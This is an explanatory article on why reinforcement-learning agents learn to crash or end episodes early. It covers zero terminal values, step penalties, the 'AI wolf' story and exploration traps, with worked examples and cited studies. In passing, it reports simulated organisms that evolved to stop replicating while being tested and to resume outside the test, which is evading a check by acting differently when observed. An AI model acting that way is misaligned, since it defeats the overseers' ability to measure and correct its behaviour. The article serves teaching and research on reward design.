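# Why game-playing agents learn to kill themselves: early termination and the value of terminal states

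## How a learning agent values the end of an episode

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward is a number that the task's designer assigns to events in the task. Researchers use the method to train programs that play video games, steer model cars and control robots. Some of these programs learn to crash, fall over or walk into a hazard as early as possible, because their estimates of future reward are higher for ending the run than for playing on. People sometimes call this "suicide", but the word describes the behaviour and implies no wish to die. This result depends on how the program calculates its estimates, especially on the number it uses for what comes after the end.

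### A character on a ledge

In a simple hypothetical platform game, a character stands on a long ledge with a pit five steps to the left and a door a hundred steps to the right. The only reward is 20 points for going through the door.

The *agent* is the program that moves the character. At each step it observes the *state* (here, only the character's position), picks an *action* (a step left or right), and receives a reward and a new state. Its *policy* is its rule for picking actions. An *episode* is one run of the game, from the starting position to the pit or the door. The pit and the door are *terminal states*, where the episode ends and no later reward counts.

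The agent tries to maximise the *return*, which is the sum of all rewards from now on, not just the next one. Later rewards usually count for less, and a *discount factor* γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, sets how much less. With γ = 0.99, the next reward counts in full, the one after it at 99%, and the one after that at about 98%. The 20 points arrive on the hundredth step, so from the starting position they are worth 20 × 0.99⁹⁹, or 7.39. Discounting also keeps the sum finite in a game that never ends.

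The *value* of a state is the return the agent can expect from there if it follows a given policy, so the same state can have different values under different policies. The starting position is worth 7.39 to an agent that walks straight to the door and 0 to an agent that always ends up in the pit. An agent that plays badly will therefore assign low values to good positions, and it will use those values to choose its next action.

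### One step of learning

Nobody gives the agent these values, so it has to estimate them from experience. It could play each episode to the end and average the returns. Most current methods instead *bootstrap*: after every step the agent compares its old estimate for the state it has just left with a target, made from the reward it has just received and its own current estimate for the state it has just reached. Then it moves the old estimate a little way towards the target. Kobayashi (2023), in *Intentionally-underestimated Value Function at Terminal State for Temporal-difference Learning with Mis-designed Reward*, gives the usual target in two cases, where r is the reward, s′ the next state and V(s′) its estimated value:

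- target = r + γV(s′), if s′ is not terminal
- target = r, if s′ is terminal

Suppose the character is at the edge of the pit, and the agent's current estimate for the next square to the right is 6. The target for stepping right is 0 + 0.99 × 6, or 5.94, and the target for stepping into the pit is 0, so the agent steps right.

Now suppose the designer wants quicker play and subtracts one point for every step (a *running cost*). The agent is still unskilled and has wandered for a long time in most episodes, so its estimate for the square to the right has fallen to −40. The target for stepping right is now −1 + 0.99 × (−40), or −40.6, while the target for stepping into the pit is −1. The pit looks almost forty points better, although the designer assigned it no reward.

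In code, one line usually covers both cases: r + γ(1 − d)V(s′), where d is 1 if the next state is terminal and 0 otherwise. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, ranks forgetting the factor (1 − d) as the most common one-line mistake in computing returns. Without it, the agent learns values for a continuation that does not exist. The factor belongs there when something in the task ended the episode, but *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2018) argues for keeping the second term, γV(s′), when a clock cut the episode short.

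### The end as a room that pays nothing

The second case of the target is r, which is the same as r + γ × 0. The agent treats everything after a terminal state as worth exactly zero, a rule called the *zero-value convention*.

The zero value of a terminal state is easier to see if we imagine that the game never stops. When the character falls into the pit, it enters a room with no exit, where every action leads back to the same room and earns a reward of zero. This is an *absorbing state*. The return is the same whether one stops adding rewards at the pit or carries on. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) use this device in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* to treat endless tasks and tasks with endings in one notation. They also observe that many algorithms that learn from an expert's demonstrations assign the zero implicitly. No line in the program sets the value of death to zero, and the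 designer may never have considered whether it should be zero.

If the end of an episode is modeled as an absorbing state that gives a reward of w per step, its value is w + γw + γ²w + … = w/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, that is 100w. A difference of one point per step between the absorbing state and the ledge is therefore worth up to 100 points when the agent chooses between them, far more than the prize behind the door.

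### What adding a constant does

Designers often add constants to rewards. A negative constant penalizes every step, and a positive one, called a *survival bonus*, gives a small reward for every step the character stays alive. Adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change which choices are best in an endless task, where only differences between rewards matter, but it can in a task that ends.

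Take a version of the ledge game without an ending: whenever the character reaches the pit or the door, it reappears at the starting position on the next step and play goes on. Add c to every reward. Call the total contribution of the constant S. The first step contributes c, and what follows is the same endless series again, one step later, so S = c + γS. Solving for S gives

S = c/(1 − γ).

This number is the same for every state and every policy, so it shifts all values equally and doesn't change the agent's choices. In the endless ledge game, always walking to the door is worth 11.66 from the start, and always walking into the pit is worth 0. With c = −1, they are worth −88.34 and −100, so walking to the door is still better by 11.66.

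Naik, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Centering*, give a small example of how large this shared part of the values can be. Three states form a loop that pays 3 points once per lap, an average of 1 per step. With γ = 0.8 the three values lie around 5, with γ = 0.9 around 10, and with γ = 0.99 around 100, while the gap between the best and worst of them stays close to 2. Only the gap bears on what to do. (The shared part isn't harmless in practice, since an agent has to learn it along with everything else. When Naik and colleagues added constants between −8 and 8 to the rewards of an endless task, a standard learning method performed very differently from one version to the next, even though the ranking of policies was identical in all of them.)

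Now put the ending back. If the episode lasts T steps, the agent collects the constant T times and then stops. The total is the endless sum minus everything after step T:

c/(1 − γ) − γᵀc/(1 − γ) = c(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ).

This depends on T, and T depends on what the agent does. With γ = 0.99 and c = +1, an episode of 5 steps gains 4.90 and an episode of 100 steps gains 63.40. With c = −1 they lose the same amounts. Without discounting the sum is simply cT, so the gains would be 5 and 100. Here is what that does to three policies on the ledge, measured from the starting position:

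| What the agent does | Original rewards | c = −1 | c = +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walks into the pit (5 steps) | 0 | −4.90 | 4.90 |
| Walks to the door (100 steps) | 7.39 | −56.00 | 70.79 |
| Paces the ledge for ever | 0 | −100 | 100 |

The best policy is different in each column. With the original rewards, it is to walk to the door. With a cost of one point per step, it is to jump into the pit, and with a survival bonus of one point per step, it is to pace up and down and never go through the door. Much smaller amounts are enough to change the best policy. A cost of 0.13 per step makes the pit better than the door, and a bonus of 0.21 makes pacing better than both.

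Negative rewards before an ending valued at zero pull an agent towards ending the episode early, which is called *termination bias*. Positive rewards pull it towards continuing, which is called *survival bias*. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025) describes the case where every step gives the same reward. If that reward is positive, the task is to make the episode as long as possible, and if it is negative, as short as possible. Such a bias is not always a mistake. Giving −1 per step is a sensible way to get an agent out of a maze quickly, provided that the only way to end the episode is to get out. Naik and colleagues use this kind of task to show how adding a constant to every reward can do harm. In their example, an agent on a grid receives −1 per step until it reaches a goal, so the best policy is the shortest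 route. Adding 1 to every reward makes them all zero, so every policy becomes equally good, including those that never reach the goal.

Textbooks ask students to prove that adding a constant to every reward makes no difference in an endless task, then to say whether the same holds for a maze. Specialists still sometimes miss this difference. Kobayashi, whose paper is about the dangers of valuing terminal states at zero, remarks in passing that adding an offset to the rewards leaves the best policy unchanged, which is true in general only if the task has no end. Müller and Kudenko point out the same oversight in an earlier paper on shifted rewards.

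Adding a constant c to every reward can change which policy is best because the designer adds it only to the rewards the program hands out, not to the zeros of the absorbing state that follows the end of an episode. If those zeros also rose by c, the tail γᵀc/(1 − γ) would be restored and the shift would be harmless again. The size of the correction needed follows from Müller and Kudenko's analysis of *potential-based reward shaping*, a technique that gives each state a score Φ and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. These additions never change which policy is best, as long as terminal states have a score of zero. A constant shift of c corresponds to giving every other state the score −c/(1 − γ). The formula then adds c on an ordinary step and c/(1 − γ) on the last step, where the next score is zero. With γ = 0.99, a designer who wants to subtract one point per step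 without changing the best policy would therefore have to subtract 100 points on the final step, whether it leads into the pit or through the door. The larger penalty makes up for the steps the agent will never play. Hardly anyone who adds a per-step penalty intends this, and it would defeat the purpose for a designer who wants the agent to finish quickly.

### When zero is neutral

When a game is really over, the value of the terminal state is zero by definition, because no more rewards will come. If the agent then prefers the pit, it has correctly solved the task the designer specified, which may not be the task the designer intended.

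Often, though, an episode is ended for convenience. Kobayashi considers robots, whose operators stop an episode for safety or to save time, although the robot could in principle have gone on collecting rewards. The value after the stop is then unknown, and software libraries generally set it to zero as a neutral choice. Kobayashi objects that zero is neutral only if the rewards average zero. More exactly, the discounted sum of the forgone rewards must be zero. Zero undervalues the ending if that sum would have been positive and overvalues it if the sum would have been negative. Kobayashi regards undervaluing as tolerable, because it makes the agent look for other endings, and overvaluing as dangerous, because it can send the agent back to the same failure repeatedly. The ledge example suggests that undervaluing is a more serious problem than Kobayashi allows, because an agent that undervalues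 every ending also undervalues the door.

Honda, Kada and Hosogaya (2026), in *ReBound*, trained a one-tenth-scale model car to drive fast around an indoor track. The car earned reward for speed and received a penalty for each crash. After a crash, a second controller backed it away from the wall, and within a few seconds it was driving again. Standard practice treats the crash as terminal and so values everything after it at zero. If the car needs n steps to crash and recover, this leaves out γⁿ times the value of the position where it resumes driving. Honda and colleagues call the loss a "hidden collision penalty" because it appears nowhere in the reward function. It grows as recovery gets faster, because the value of that position is discounted less.

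In a simulated copy of the track, the return that counts driving after recovery was about 26 at points far from any crash. Just before a crash, it fell by about a third, which fits the average recovery time of 38 steps (0.99³⁸ is 0.68). The return that stops at the crash fell almost to zero.

In simulation on this track, the car that treated crashes as terminal crashed in 70% of its test runs, against 3% for the car trained with the new method, and scored 52.9 against 139.7, even though a hidden penalty might be expected to make it timid. Honda and colleagues attribute this to a drop in value at the wall so steep that the network blurs it, just where the car most needs accurate estimates. However, these scores are a poor measure of the harm done by the zero terminal value. The corrected target on its own scored 47.4, no better than the terminal one, and the improvement appeared only when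 Honda and colleagues also subtracted the average reward from every reward, as Naik and colleagues recommend for endless tasks. The hidden penalty follows from the algebra and doesn't depend on the scores.

Honda and colleagues also tested the opposite error. A third version of the car still counted future rewards after a crash but treated the whole recovery as a single step, so crashing reduced the expected return by little more than the explicit penalty. That car drove too aggressively and crashed in every test run.

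The car earned positive reward for speed, so a value of zero after the crash made crashing look worse than it was. If the designers had instead penalized it for every second on the track, the value of driving on would have been negative, and the same zero would have acted as a hidden reward for hitting the wall.

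## A wolf that learned to run into a boulder

In March 2021, a story spread on the Chinese web about a game with that kind of penalty. Researchers were training a program to steer wolves in a simulated field with sheep and boulders. The wolves were supposed to eat as many sheep as possible. After many rounds of training, a wolf would run into a boulder instead and die.

ChinAI's *The AI Wolf Refuses to Play the Game*, an issue of a newsletter in which Jeff Ding translates Chinese writing about AI, lists the rewards:

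- +10 for catching a sheep
- −1 for running into a boulder
- −0.1 for each second of delay in catching a sheep

The last item is a penalty that accumulates over time. The one before it is a terminal penalty for hitting a boulder, so the designers had tried to discourage the wolves from doing that.

One of the designers, who goes by Sdust, said the wolves got worse at catching sheep during the first round of training. That round lasted 20,000 iterations, according to the newsletter ChinAI, which doesn't define an iteration. It could mean a whole episode or a single update of the neural network. Running into the boulder lost fewer points than chasing a sheep and failing to catch it, because the time penalty kept adding up during the chase. With more training, the wolves eventually learned to catch sheep.

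### When a crash costs less than a hunt

The rewards alone don't settle whether the boulder was a good choice. That also depends on how long things take, and the published account gives no timings, so the ones here are assumptions. Say that a successful hunt takes 10 seconds, that a failed hunt lasts 30 seconds before the episode ends, and that a wolf can reach a boulder in 2 seconds. Say also that one catch ends the episode, and ignore discounting. The returns are then:

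- successful hunt: 10 − 10 × 0.1 = 9
- failed hunt: −30 × 0.1 = −3
- crash: −1 − 2 × 0.1 = −1.2

The crash is a poor result, but it is better than a failed hunt. If a fraction p of hunts succeed, the average return from hunting is

9p − 3(1 − p) = 12p − 3,

which is greater than −1.2 when p is greater than 0.15. A wolf that catches its sheep in 10% of hunts averages −1.8 and would do better to crash. At 20% it averages −0.6 and should hunt, although it still loses points on average. At 90% it averages 7.8, and crashing would be absurd.

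The 15% break-even rate falls to 12.5% if the boulder is 5 seconds away instead of 2, and to about 13% if rewards are discounted by 1% per second. The length of a failed hunt matters far more. The break-even rate is 7% if the wolf fails after 20 seconds, 32% if it fails after a minute, and 51% if it fails after two minutes. If a failed hunt lasts less than 12 seconds, its total penalty is smaller than that of crashing, so even a wolf that never catches anything has no reason to run into the boulder.

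Even a very slow hunt scores better than running into the boulder if the wolf is certain to catch a sheep eventually. Without any assumption about failed hunts, we can calculate that such a wolf should keep hunting as long as the chase takes less than 112 seconds, because a 112-second chase scores 10 − 112 × 0.1 = −1.2, the same as the crash.

The same arithmetic applies at every moment of the episode, because nothing the wolf does next can recover the penalty for time already elapsed. A wolf with no chance of a catch and a boulder 2 seconds away loses least by crashing immediately if more than 12 seconds remain, and by wandering until the episode ends if fewer remain. A crash therefore reduces the wolf's losses most at the start, when the most time remains.

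Crashing into the boulder is attractive to a bad hunter only because it ends the game. If the game continued after the crash, the wolf would lose 1 point for crashing and still lose 0.1 points per second until the 30 seconds were over. Crashing and then catching nothing would score −4, which is worse than the −3 for a failed hunt without a crash.

### Bad rewards or too little training?

Some people who read the story questioned how the designers had set the rewards. Sdust replied in a video on Bilibili, a Chinese video site, that the main problem was too few training iterations.

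ChinAI's *China's Tech Industry and Carbon Neutrality*, the earlier issue that first mentioned the wolf, had treated its behaviour as a result of misspecification. It presented the wolf right after recommending a primer by Tim Rudner and Helen Toner, who define "specification" as setting a system's goal so that its behaviour matches what its operator intends. On that view, the wolf did what the points rewarded, but the points didn't reflect what its operator intended.

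The rewards support Sdust's view of which policy is best. A competent hunter scores 9 and a wolf that crashes scores at most −1, so the designers' rewards rank the behaviour they wanted highest. The gap is wider if several sheep are available in one episode. More training could therefore help the wolf, and apparently it did. In the ledge game with a penalty of one point per step, jumping into the pit was the best policy, so more training would only have made the agent better at jumping.

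But the rewards rank bad policies as well as good ones. With the assumed timings, the skilled hunter scores highest, the wolf that crashes comes second and the wolf that hunts without success comes last. The designers presumably wanted the last two the other way round, or they wouldn't have penalized the boulder. Every wolf starts out as a bad hunter, so early in training its realistic options are to hunt without success or to crash quickly, and crashing scores higher.

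It also makes "too little training" a slightly misleading description, because these wolves caught fewer sheep as training went on, rather than starting out bad at hunting and slowly improving. Training was probably working in the sense that it raised their scores. Moving from failed hunts to quick crashes improves the average return from about −3 to −1.2, but it looks like a decline to an observer who counts sheep.

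The designers could also have changed the rewards. Here is what some other choices would have done, with the same assumed timings:

| Rewards | Successful hunt | Failed hunt | Crash | Hunting pays if the success rate is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As reported | 9 | −3 | −1.2 | 15% |
| Time penalty doubled to 0.2 | 8 | −6 | −1.4 | 33% |
| Time penalty halved to 0.05 | 9.5 | −1.5 | −1.1 | 3.6% |
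| No time penalty | 10 | 0 | −1 | 0% (always pays) |
| Boulder penalty raised to 3 | 9 | −3 | −3.2 | 0% (always pays) |
| Sheep reward raised to 100 | 99 | −3 | −1.2 | 1.8% |

Removing the time penalty eliminates the incentive to crash, and so does any boulder penalty above 2.8, the total time penalty the wolf avoids by not running for another 28 seconds. Raising the reward for sheep helps a beginner less than the 1.8% in the table suggests. The time penalty affects a wolf's estimates from the first second, but the 100 points have no effect on them until it catches a sheep.

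These calculations only compare how the choices score, and they don't guarantee that a wolf would have learned well under the altered rewards. Without a time penalty, it would have had less reason to hurry, and large penalties for dying can cause other problems. Still, the calculations suggest that the two diagnoses are compatible. The rewards made crashing the better choice for a wolf that couldn't hunt, and the short training left the wolf unable to hunt, so changing either could have been enough to prevent the crashing.

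Longer training was the riskier remedy, though, because crashing also gives the wolf less practice. A wolf that hits a boulder after 2 seconds gets one-fifteenth of the experience of a wolf that chases a sheep for 30 seconds. If it crashed every time, extra iterations would teach it nothing about hunting. To learn hunting, it has to keep catching a sheep now and then, either by chance or because the training method makes it try random actions.

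The wolf could still learn to hunt because some hunts are much easier than others. Suppose it succeeds in 5% of hunts overall, but in half of those that start right next to a sheep. Hunting from there averages 3 points, or slightly more if the hunt takes less time, so the wolf should hunt when it starts near a sheep and crash when it starts far away. The easy hunts would give it practice, and as it improved, hunting would score better than crashing from further away too. Something like this may have happened in the wolf game, but that is a guess. It is easier to follow how a crashing habit grows step by step in a simpler task with a single wall.

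The published evidence is not enough to determine how the wolves recovered. ChinAI names no learning algorithm, shows no learning curves and reports no repeat runs. It doesn't give how many iterations the wolves took to improve, or rule out that the designers changed something else at the same time. With only one success after longer training, it's hard to tell whether crashing was a stage that most wolves would go through and leave, or an accident of one run.

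Learning curves would be particularly useful if they showed the number of hunts and the success rate per hunt separately. If the wolves hunted less often but succeeded at the same rate, the boulder habit would explain the decline in catches. If the success rate fell too, there would have to be another cause, such as the sheep learning to escape, if the designers were also training them. A better test of the dispute would compare three groups of wolves: one with the original rewards and 20,000 iterations, one with the same rewards and more iterations, and one with 20,000 iterations and a larger boulder penalty. The designers have already tried roughly the first two, but without the repeats needed for a convincing comparison.

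### The wolf as a tired worker

Xinzhiyuan (AI Era), a Chinese outlet that covers AI, collected Weibo posts about the experiment in which people recognized their own burnout in the wolf. One person wrote that it explained why so many young people no longer wanted to work hard. Another compared the wolves to temporary workers, the points they lost each second to their youth, and the sheep to promotions, bonuses and a desirable marriage. In this reading, running into the rock was *tangping*, or "lying flat", a popular term for refusing to work overtime and dropping out of the competition.

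The mood was common in China that year. The Christian Science Monitor's *All work no play Chinese millennials opt to lie flat instead* describes Cao Sheng, an advertising account director in Guangzhou whose team was working ever longer hours for little return. Cao called it *neijuan*, usually translated as "involution", the feeling of running on a treadmill that keeps speeding up.

The story also prompted discussion of AI safety. ChinAI points to a thread on the question-and-answer site Zhihu that collected 28 examples of AI systems behaving unexpectedly. In one, simulated organisms "played dead" and so avoided deletion, which is almost the opposite of the wolf ending its own episode. The computer scientist Charles Ofria wanted to stop the organisms from evolving to replicate faster, so Ofria measured each mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment and deleted any that replicated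 faster than their parents. The population evolved to stop replicating during the test and to start again outside it.

The comparison with workers is inexact because the sheep in the Weibo post are "never attainable", while the sheep in the game were only hard for a beginner to catch. If practice could never raise the success rate above zero, every hunt would end at −3 and running into the boulder would be the best policy.

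## A corridor with a wall at one end: when crashing is the best policy

Whether the boulder was ever the wolf's best move depended on timings that nobody published. In a corridor with a wall at one end, we can work out everything. The corridor is twenty cells long and the agent starts in the first one. A step to the left takes it into the wall, which ends the episode with a reward of −1. Twenty steps to the right take it to the goal, which ends the episode with +1. Every move costs c, including the last, and there is no discounting. The two returns are:

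- crash at once: −1 − c
- walk to the goal: 1 − 20c

Crashing gives up 2 points of reward but saves 19 moves, so it is better when the penalty per move, c, is above 2/19, or about 0.105. At c = 0.10, reaching the goal yields −1.00 and crashing yields −1.10, so the agent should walk to the goal. At c = 0.11, reaching the goal yields −1.20 and crashing yields −1.11, so crashing is the best policy no matter how long the agent trains.

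The threshold depends on how much further away the goal is than the wall. From the second cell, crashing saves only 17 moves, so c has to exceed 2/17, or about 0.118, for crashing to be worthwhile. At c = 0.11, an agent should crash from the first cell and walk to the goal from every other cell. From the tenth cell, the threshold is 2 points per move. In the right half of the corridor, crashing is never worthwhile because the goal is closer than the wall.

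If the goal is blocked, we need a discount factor, here 0.99, to give an endless walk a finite return. At a penalty of 0.1 per move, walking forever is worth −0.1/(1 − 0.99) = −10, while crashing is still worth −1.1. Crashing is the best policy in the blocked corridor whenever the penalty per move is above 1/99, or about 0.01, which is about a tenth of the threshold in the open corridor. Blocking the goal causes this drop, since discounting only moves the open corridor's threshold from 0.105 to 0.106. The blocked corridor matters because an agent that has never reached the goal has no evidence that its corridor is open.

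### The same switch in a textbook grid

The best-known example of a policy that changes with the step cost comes from the chapter *Making Complex Decisions* in Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook on artificial intelligence. Their grid is four squares wide and three high, with one square blocked. The top right corner is an exit worth +1, and the square below it is an exit worth −1. The agent starts at the bottom left. Each move has an 80% chance of going where the agent intends and a 10% chance of going to each side. Rewards are not discounted.

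| Reward per step | Best policy |
|---|---|
| Below −1.6284 | Head for the nearest exit, even if it is the −1 |
| −0.4278 to −0.0850 | Take the shortest route to the +1 and risk slipping into the −1 |
| −0.04 | Take a longer route where the short one passes the −1 |
| −0.0221 to 0 | Take no risk at all, even if that means bumping into a wall many times |
| Above 0 | Stay away from both exits for ever |

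The last row shows survival bias, and the first shows termination bias at full strength, which takes a far higher penalty per move here than in the corridor because the good exit is so close. From the square beside the −1 exit, the +1 is only two moves away, so ending the episode at −1 saves one move. Without slips, that would be worthwhile only if the penalty were above 2. *Markov Decision Processes, Part 1* (Gao, 2021) shows the best policy for each square, and has the agent step towards the +1 from this one even in the range with the highest penalties. Solving the equations for the grid shows that this is right only up to a penalty of about 1.65. Above that, the agent should step straight into the −1.

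When the agent can slip, a higher step penalty has an effect it doesn't have in the corridor. It makes the agent accept a greater risk of falling into the bad exit, even while the penalty is still far too low for the agent to seek that exit out. A designer who raised the penalty from 0.04 to 0.10 would see more deaths, all of them accidents on the way to the +1.

*Exercise 17.7* in AIMA-exercises asks students to find every threshold in the grid, and its hint leads to a more general result. The expected return of any fixed policy is linear in the step reward, with a slope equal to the expected number of steps. Raising the step penalty, c, therefore lowers the return most for policies with long episodes. In the corridor, each unit of c lowers the return by 20 for reaching the goal and by 1 for crashing. Raising the penalty can therefore only switch the best policy to one with shorter episodes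 on average, and a high enough penalty always makes the fastest exit best, whatever its terminal reward.

### A rare reward gives no reason to die

People sometimes blame a *sparse* reward, one that the agent seldom receives, when an agent learns to kill itself. The corridor's only prize is sparse, but sparseness alone doesn't make the wall attractive. Here is how the wall compares with endless wandering for an agent that hasn't found the goal, with a discount factor of 0.99:

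| Cost per move | Penalty at the wall | Crash at once | Wander for ever | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Neither |
| 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | Wander |
| 0.1 | 0 | −0.1 | −10 | Crash |
| 0.1 | 1 | −1.1 | −10 | Crash |

Only the running cost gives the agent a reason to crash. With no running cost and no penalty, it is indifferent. If it moves at random, it reaches the goal before the wall in one episode out of 21, and it needs 420 moves on average to reach the goal for the first time. With a penalty alone, it learns to avoid the wall after a single crash, then moves at random through the rest of the corridor and finds the goal in about 400 moves.

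Designers have a good reason to add a penalty for every move, though. In *Exploration with and without a Map*, Koenig and Simmons study a learner that loses 1 point per move, starts with every estimate at zero and always picks the move with the highest estimate. Each move it tries gets a negative estimate, so it favors moves it hasn't tried. With n states it reaches a goal in at most the order of n³ moves, and no method that starts without a map has a better worst-case order. *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* (2022) recounts that if the only reward is +1 at the goal, the same kind of learner can take exponentially longer as the number of states grows. The corridor is easier because a wrong step sets the agent back only one cell. If every wrong step sent the agent back to the start, it would have to guess right twenty times in a row, a chance of about one in a million.

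Koenig and Simmons, however, assume that the learner can get from any state to any other, which rules out fatal walls. If there is a fatal wall next to the start, the learner can also avoid further penalties of the same kind by crashing into it.

### Learning the corridor by hand

At c = 0.10 the agent should walk to the goal, but this earns only 0.10 points more than crashing. It may not learn to do so, and a few updates are enough to show why.

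*Q-learning* is a bootstrapping method that keeps a separate estimate for each move in each cell and builds its target from the highest estimate in the next cell. With a learning rate of 0.5, each update moves an estimate halfway to its target. All estimates start at zero. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose the agent can't turn back once it has left the first cell, so its only choice is between the wall and the long walk.

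The target for crashing is always −1 − 0.1 + 0 = −1.1. The last term is the terminal state's value, which is fixed at zero, so nothing in the target is uncertain. The estimate goes to −0.55, then −0.825, then −0.9625, and after seven crashes it is within 0.01 of −1.1.

On the first walk to the goal, each of the first nineteen cells gets the target −0.1 + 0, because the next cell's estimate is still zero, and its own estimate drops to −0.05. Only the twentieth cell gets any of the prize. Its target is −0.1 + 1 = 0.9, and its estimate rises to 0.45. On the second walk, the nineteenth cell gets the target −0.1 + 0.45, and so on:

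| | Crash | First cell, walk | Cell 18 | Cell 19 | Cell 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After 1 try | −0.55 | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 | 0.45 |
| After 2 tries | −0.825 | −0.10 | −0.10 | 0.15 | 0.675 |
| After 3 tries | −0.9625 | −0.15 | −0.025 | 0.3625 | 0.7875 |
| True value | −1.10 | −1.00 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.90 |

The prize's effect on the estimates moves back one cell per walk, so it first reaches the start on the twentieth walk, with a weight of about one in a million (0.5 multiplied by itself twenty times). The step penalty applies in every cell, so it lowers the estimate at the start by 0.05 on every walk, beginning with the first. After twenty walks the estimate happens to be correct, at −1.00, but it keeps falling. It reaches its lowest point, −1.49, after 33 walks and doesn't climb back above −1.10 until the 47th.

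If the agent always picks the move with the higher estimate, it never gets that far. After its first crash, the estimates are −0.55 for crashing and no lower than −0.05 for walking, so it walks. It keeps walking until the estimate for walking drops below −0.55, crashes once, goes back to walking, and so on. In its first 38 episodes, it reaches the goal 23 times and crashes 15 times. The estimate for walking is then −1.15, while the estimate for crashing can't fall below −1.10, so the agent crashes in every episode from the 39th on.

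The agent is in an exploration trap: its estimate for the walk is wrong, and only more walks could correct it, but the wrong estimate stops it from walking. Each new crash confirms an estimate that was already accurate and adds no information about the goal. A higher learning rate doesn't help. Even at a rate of 1, where each estimate jumps straight to its target, the agent still falls into the trap after 12 successful walks. If the agent could turn back, the numbers would be different, but the prize's value would still have to spread back through the same twenty cells.

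### Getting a table-based agent out

Two standard features of Q-learning usually free an agent like this. One is forced exploration. In a common version, *ε-greedy* (epsilon-greedy), the agent makes a small share of its choices at random. If the share is 10%, the trapped agent sets off for the goal in about one episode out of 20. It needs 24 more walks to bring its estimate for walking back above −1.10, which takes about 480 episodes, and after that it walks by choice. The crashes in between don't lower that estimate, because a table stores the estimates for walking and crashing separately.

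The other is the starting estimate. The zeros sent the agent away from the wall after its first crash, since an untried walk at 0 looked better than a wall at −0.55. Starting at zero is enough in many tasks with a running cost, but here it is too low for the last nine cells before the goal, which are worth between 0.1 and 0.9. If every estimate started at 1, which is more than any move in the corridor is worth, the estimate for the walk would fall to −1.00 and never go below it. The agent would crash at most five times before the wall's estimate fell below −1.00, and then it would walk to the goal in every episode, without any random choices.

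Whether zero is a high or a low starting estimate depends on the rewards. *Guarantees for Epsilon-Greedy Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (2022) gives an example in which an agent that starts with estimates of zero needs exponentially many episodes when the only reward is at the goal. With reshaped rewards for the same task, estimates of zero are optimistic and the agent learns quickly. Müller and Kudenko describe how low starting estimates can make an agent settle on whichever poor action it tried early, because even a poor result beats the estimates for everything it hasn't tried.

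### Why neural networks and policy gradients are less safe

Most current agents use a neural network instead of a table, and learning from a crash changes weights that also determine the estimates for moves the agent hasn't made. A designer can start the network with high outputs, but a few updates may lower the estimates for untried moves along with those for tried ones. *Optimistic Exploration even with a Pessimistic Initialisation* (2020) concludes that optimistic starting values don't work with neural networks. It proposes counting how often the agent has tried each action in each state, and adding to each estimate a bonus that shrinks as the count rises.

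*Policy-gradient* methods have a different weakness. They directly raise the probability of actions that score better than the agent's current average, so the actions they favour depend on how well the agent already plays. In the original corridor, where the agent can turn back, moving at random scores −2.9 on average at c = 0.10. Stepping right and then moving at random scores −4.7, while stepping left scores −1.1. For an agent that plays this badly, stepping left really is better, by 3.6 points. Stepping right is better only if the agent also steps right at least 97.5% of the time afterwards. Even at c = 0.05, where the goal is worth 0 and the crash −1.05, it has to step right about 73% of the time.

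Once the agent has learned to crash, the method is slow to undo it. Mei and Osband (2026), in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, analyse the usual version, in which each action has a numerical preference and a higher preference means a higher probability. The preference for an action changes at the rate

probability of the action × (its return − the agent's average return).

If we treat the corridor as a single choice between walking to the goal (−1.0), crashing (−1.1) and wandering at random (−2.9), an agent that crashes 98% of the time and does each of the others 1% of the time has an average return of −1.117. Walking beats that average by 0.117 and crashing by only 0.017. But the preference for each action grows in proportion to this advantage multiplied by the action's probability, so the preference for crashing grows about 14 times as fast. Crashing beats the average only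 because occasional wandering lowers it. By Mei and Osband's formula, the preference for walking would grow faster only if the agent were more than about nine times as likely to walk as to wander.

In one example, an agent chooses among three options worth 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. It starts with probabilities of 1%, 5% and 94%, so at first it nearly always picks the worst. It then drifts towards the second-best option and takes more than 7,000 updates to escape. The gradients are exact, meaning they are calculated from the true return of every option without having to try any of them, so the delay comes entirely from the update rule.

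The method does eventually escape. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) includes a theorem that policy gradients of this kind converge to the best policy if the agent has a separate preference for every action in every state, exact gradients and a small enough learning rate. The theorem gives no useful limit on how long this takes, and Mei and Osband note that it can take exponentially long. Its conditions also exclude most practical agents, which use neural networks and estimate their gradients from the episodes they play.

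Learning from sampled episodes can make the trap permanent. Suppose an agent keeps crashing, and its chance of walking in episode n shrinks as 1/n. These chances add up to infinity, so it will always walk again eventually. If they shrink as 1/n², they add up to only 1.64, and the chance that it never walks from the second episode on is exactly one half. *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (2021) proves more generally that if a method samples only an inferior action, and its probability of choosing any other action shrinks faster than 1/n as it does so, there is a positive probability that it will repeat the inferior action for ever. *Beyond variance reduction* (2020) recommends the same solution as for the table, which is to choose actions by a separate rule that gives every action a sufficiently high probability, and to learn from those actions.

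Crashing may have been the best policy in a recent robotics experiment. In *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*, Hao (2026) used a policy-gradient method to train a simulated robot arm to reach a target behind two pillars. The arm received a penalty of 0.05 per step, a further penalty for its distance from the target, and a reward of 5 for reaching it. In preliminary runs, a collision ended the episode, and an arm trained without an extra penalty for coming close to the pillars ended up colliding in 100% of episodes. Hao then let the arm pass through the pillars and continue the episode, with a penalty of 0.2 per step for doing so. Still without the proximity penalty, the arm learned to go round the pillars, and in tests with pillars of the same size it reached the target without a collision 92.5% of the time.

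The change is consistent with the corridor example, since an arm that can continue after a collision can still reach the target. But it doesn't show that the first arm was colliding to escape the running cost. The straight line from the start to every target crossed at least one pillar, so an arm that headed straight for the target would also have collided every time. The arm's path would distinguish the two explanations, because an arm that collides to end the episode should take the quickest way to a pillar, even when that pillar isn't between it and the target.

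## Agents that copy an expert and end the episode early

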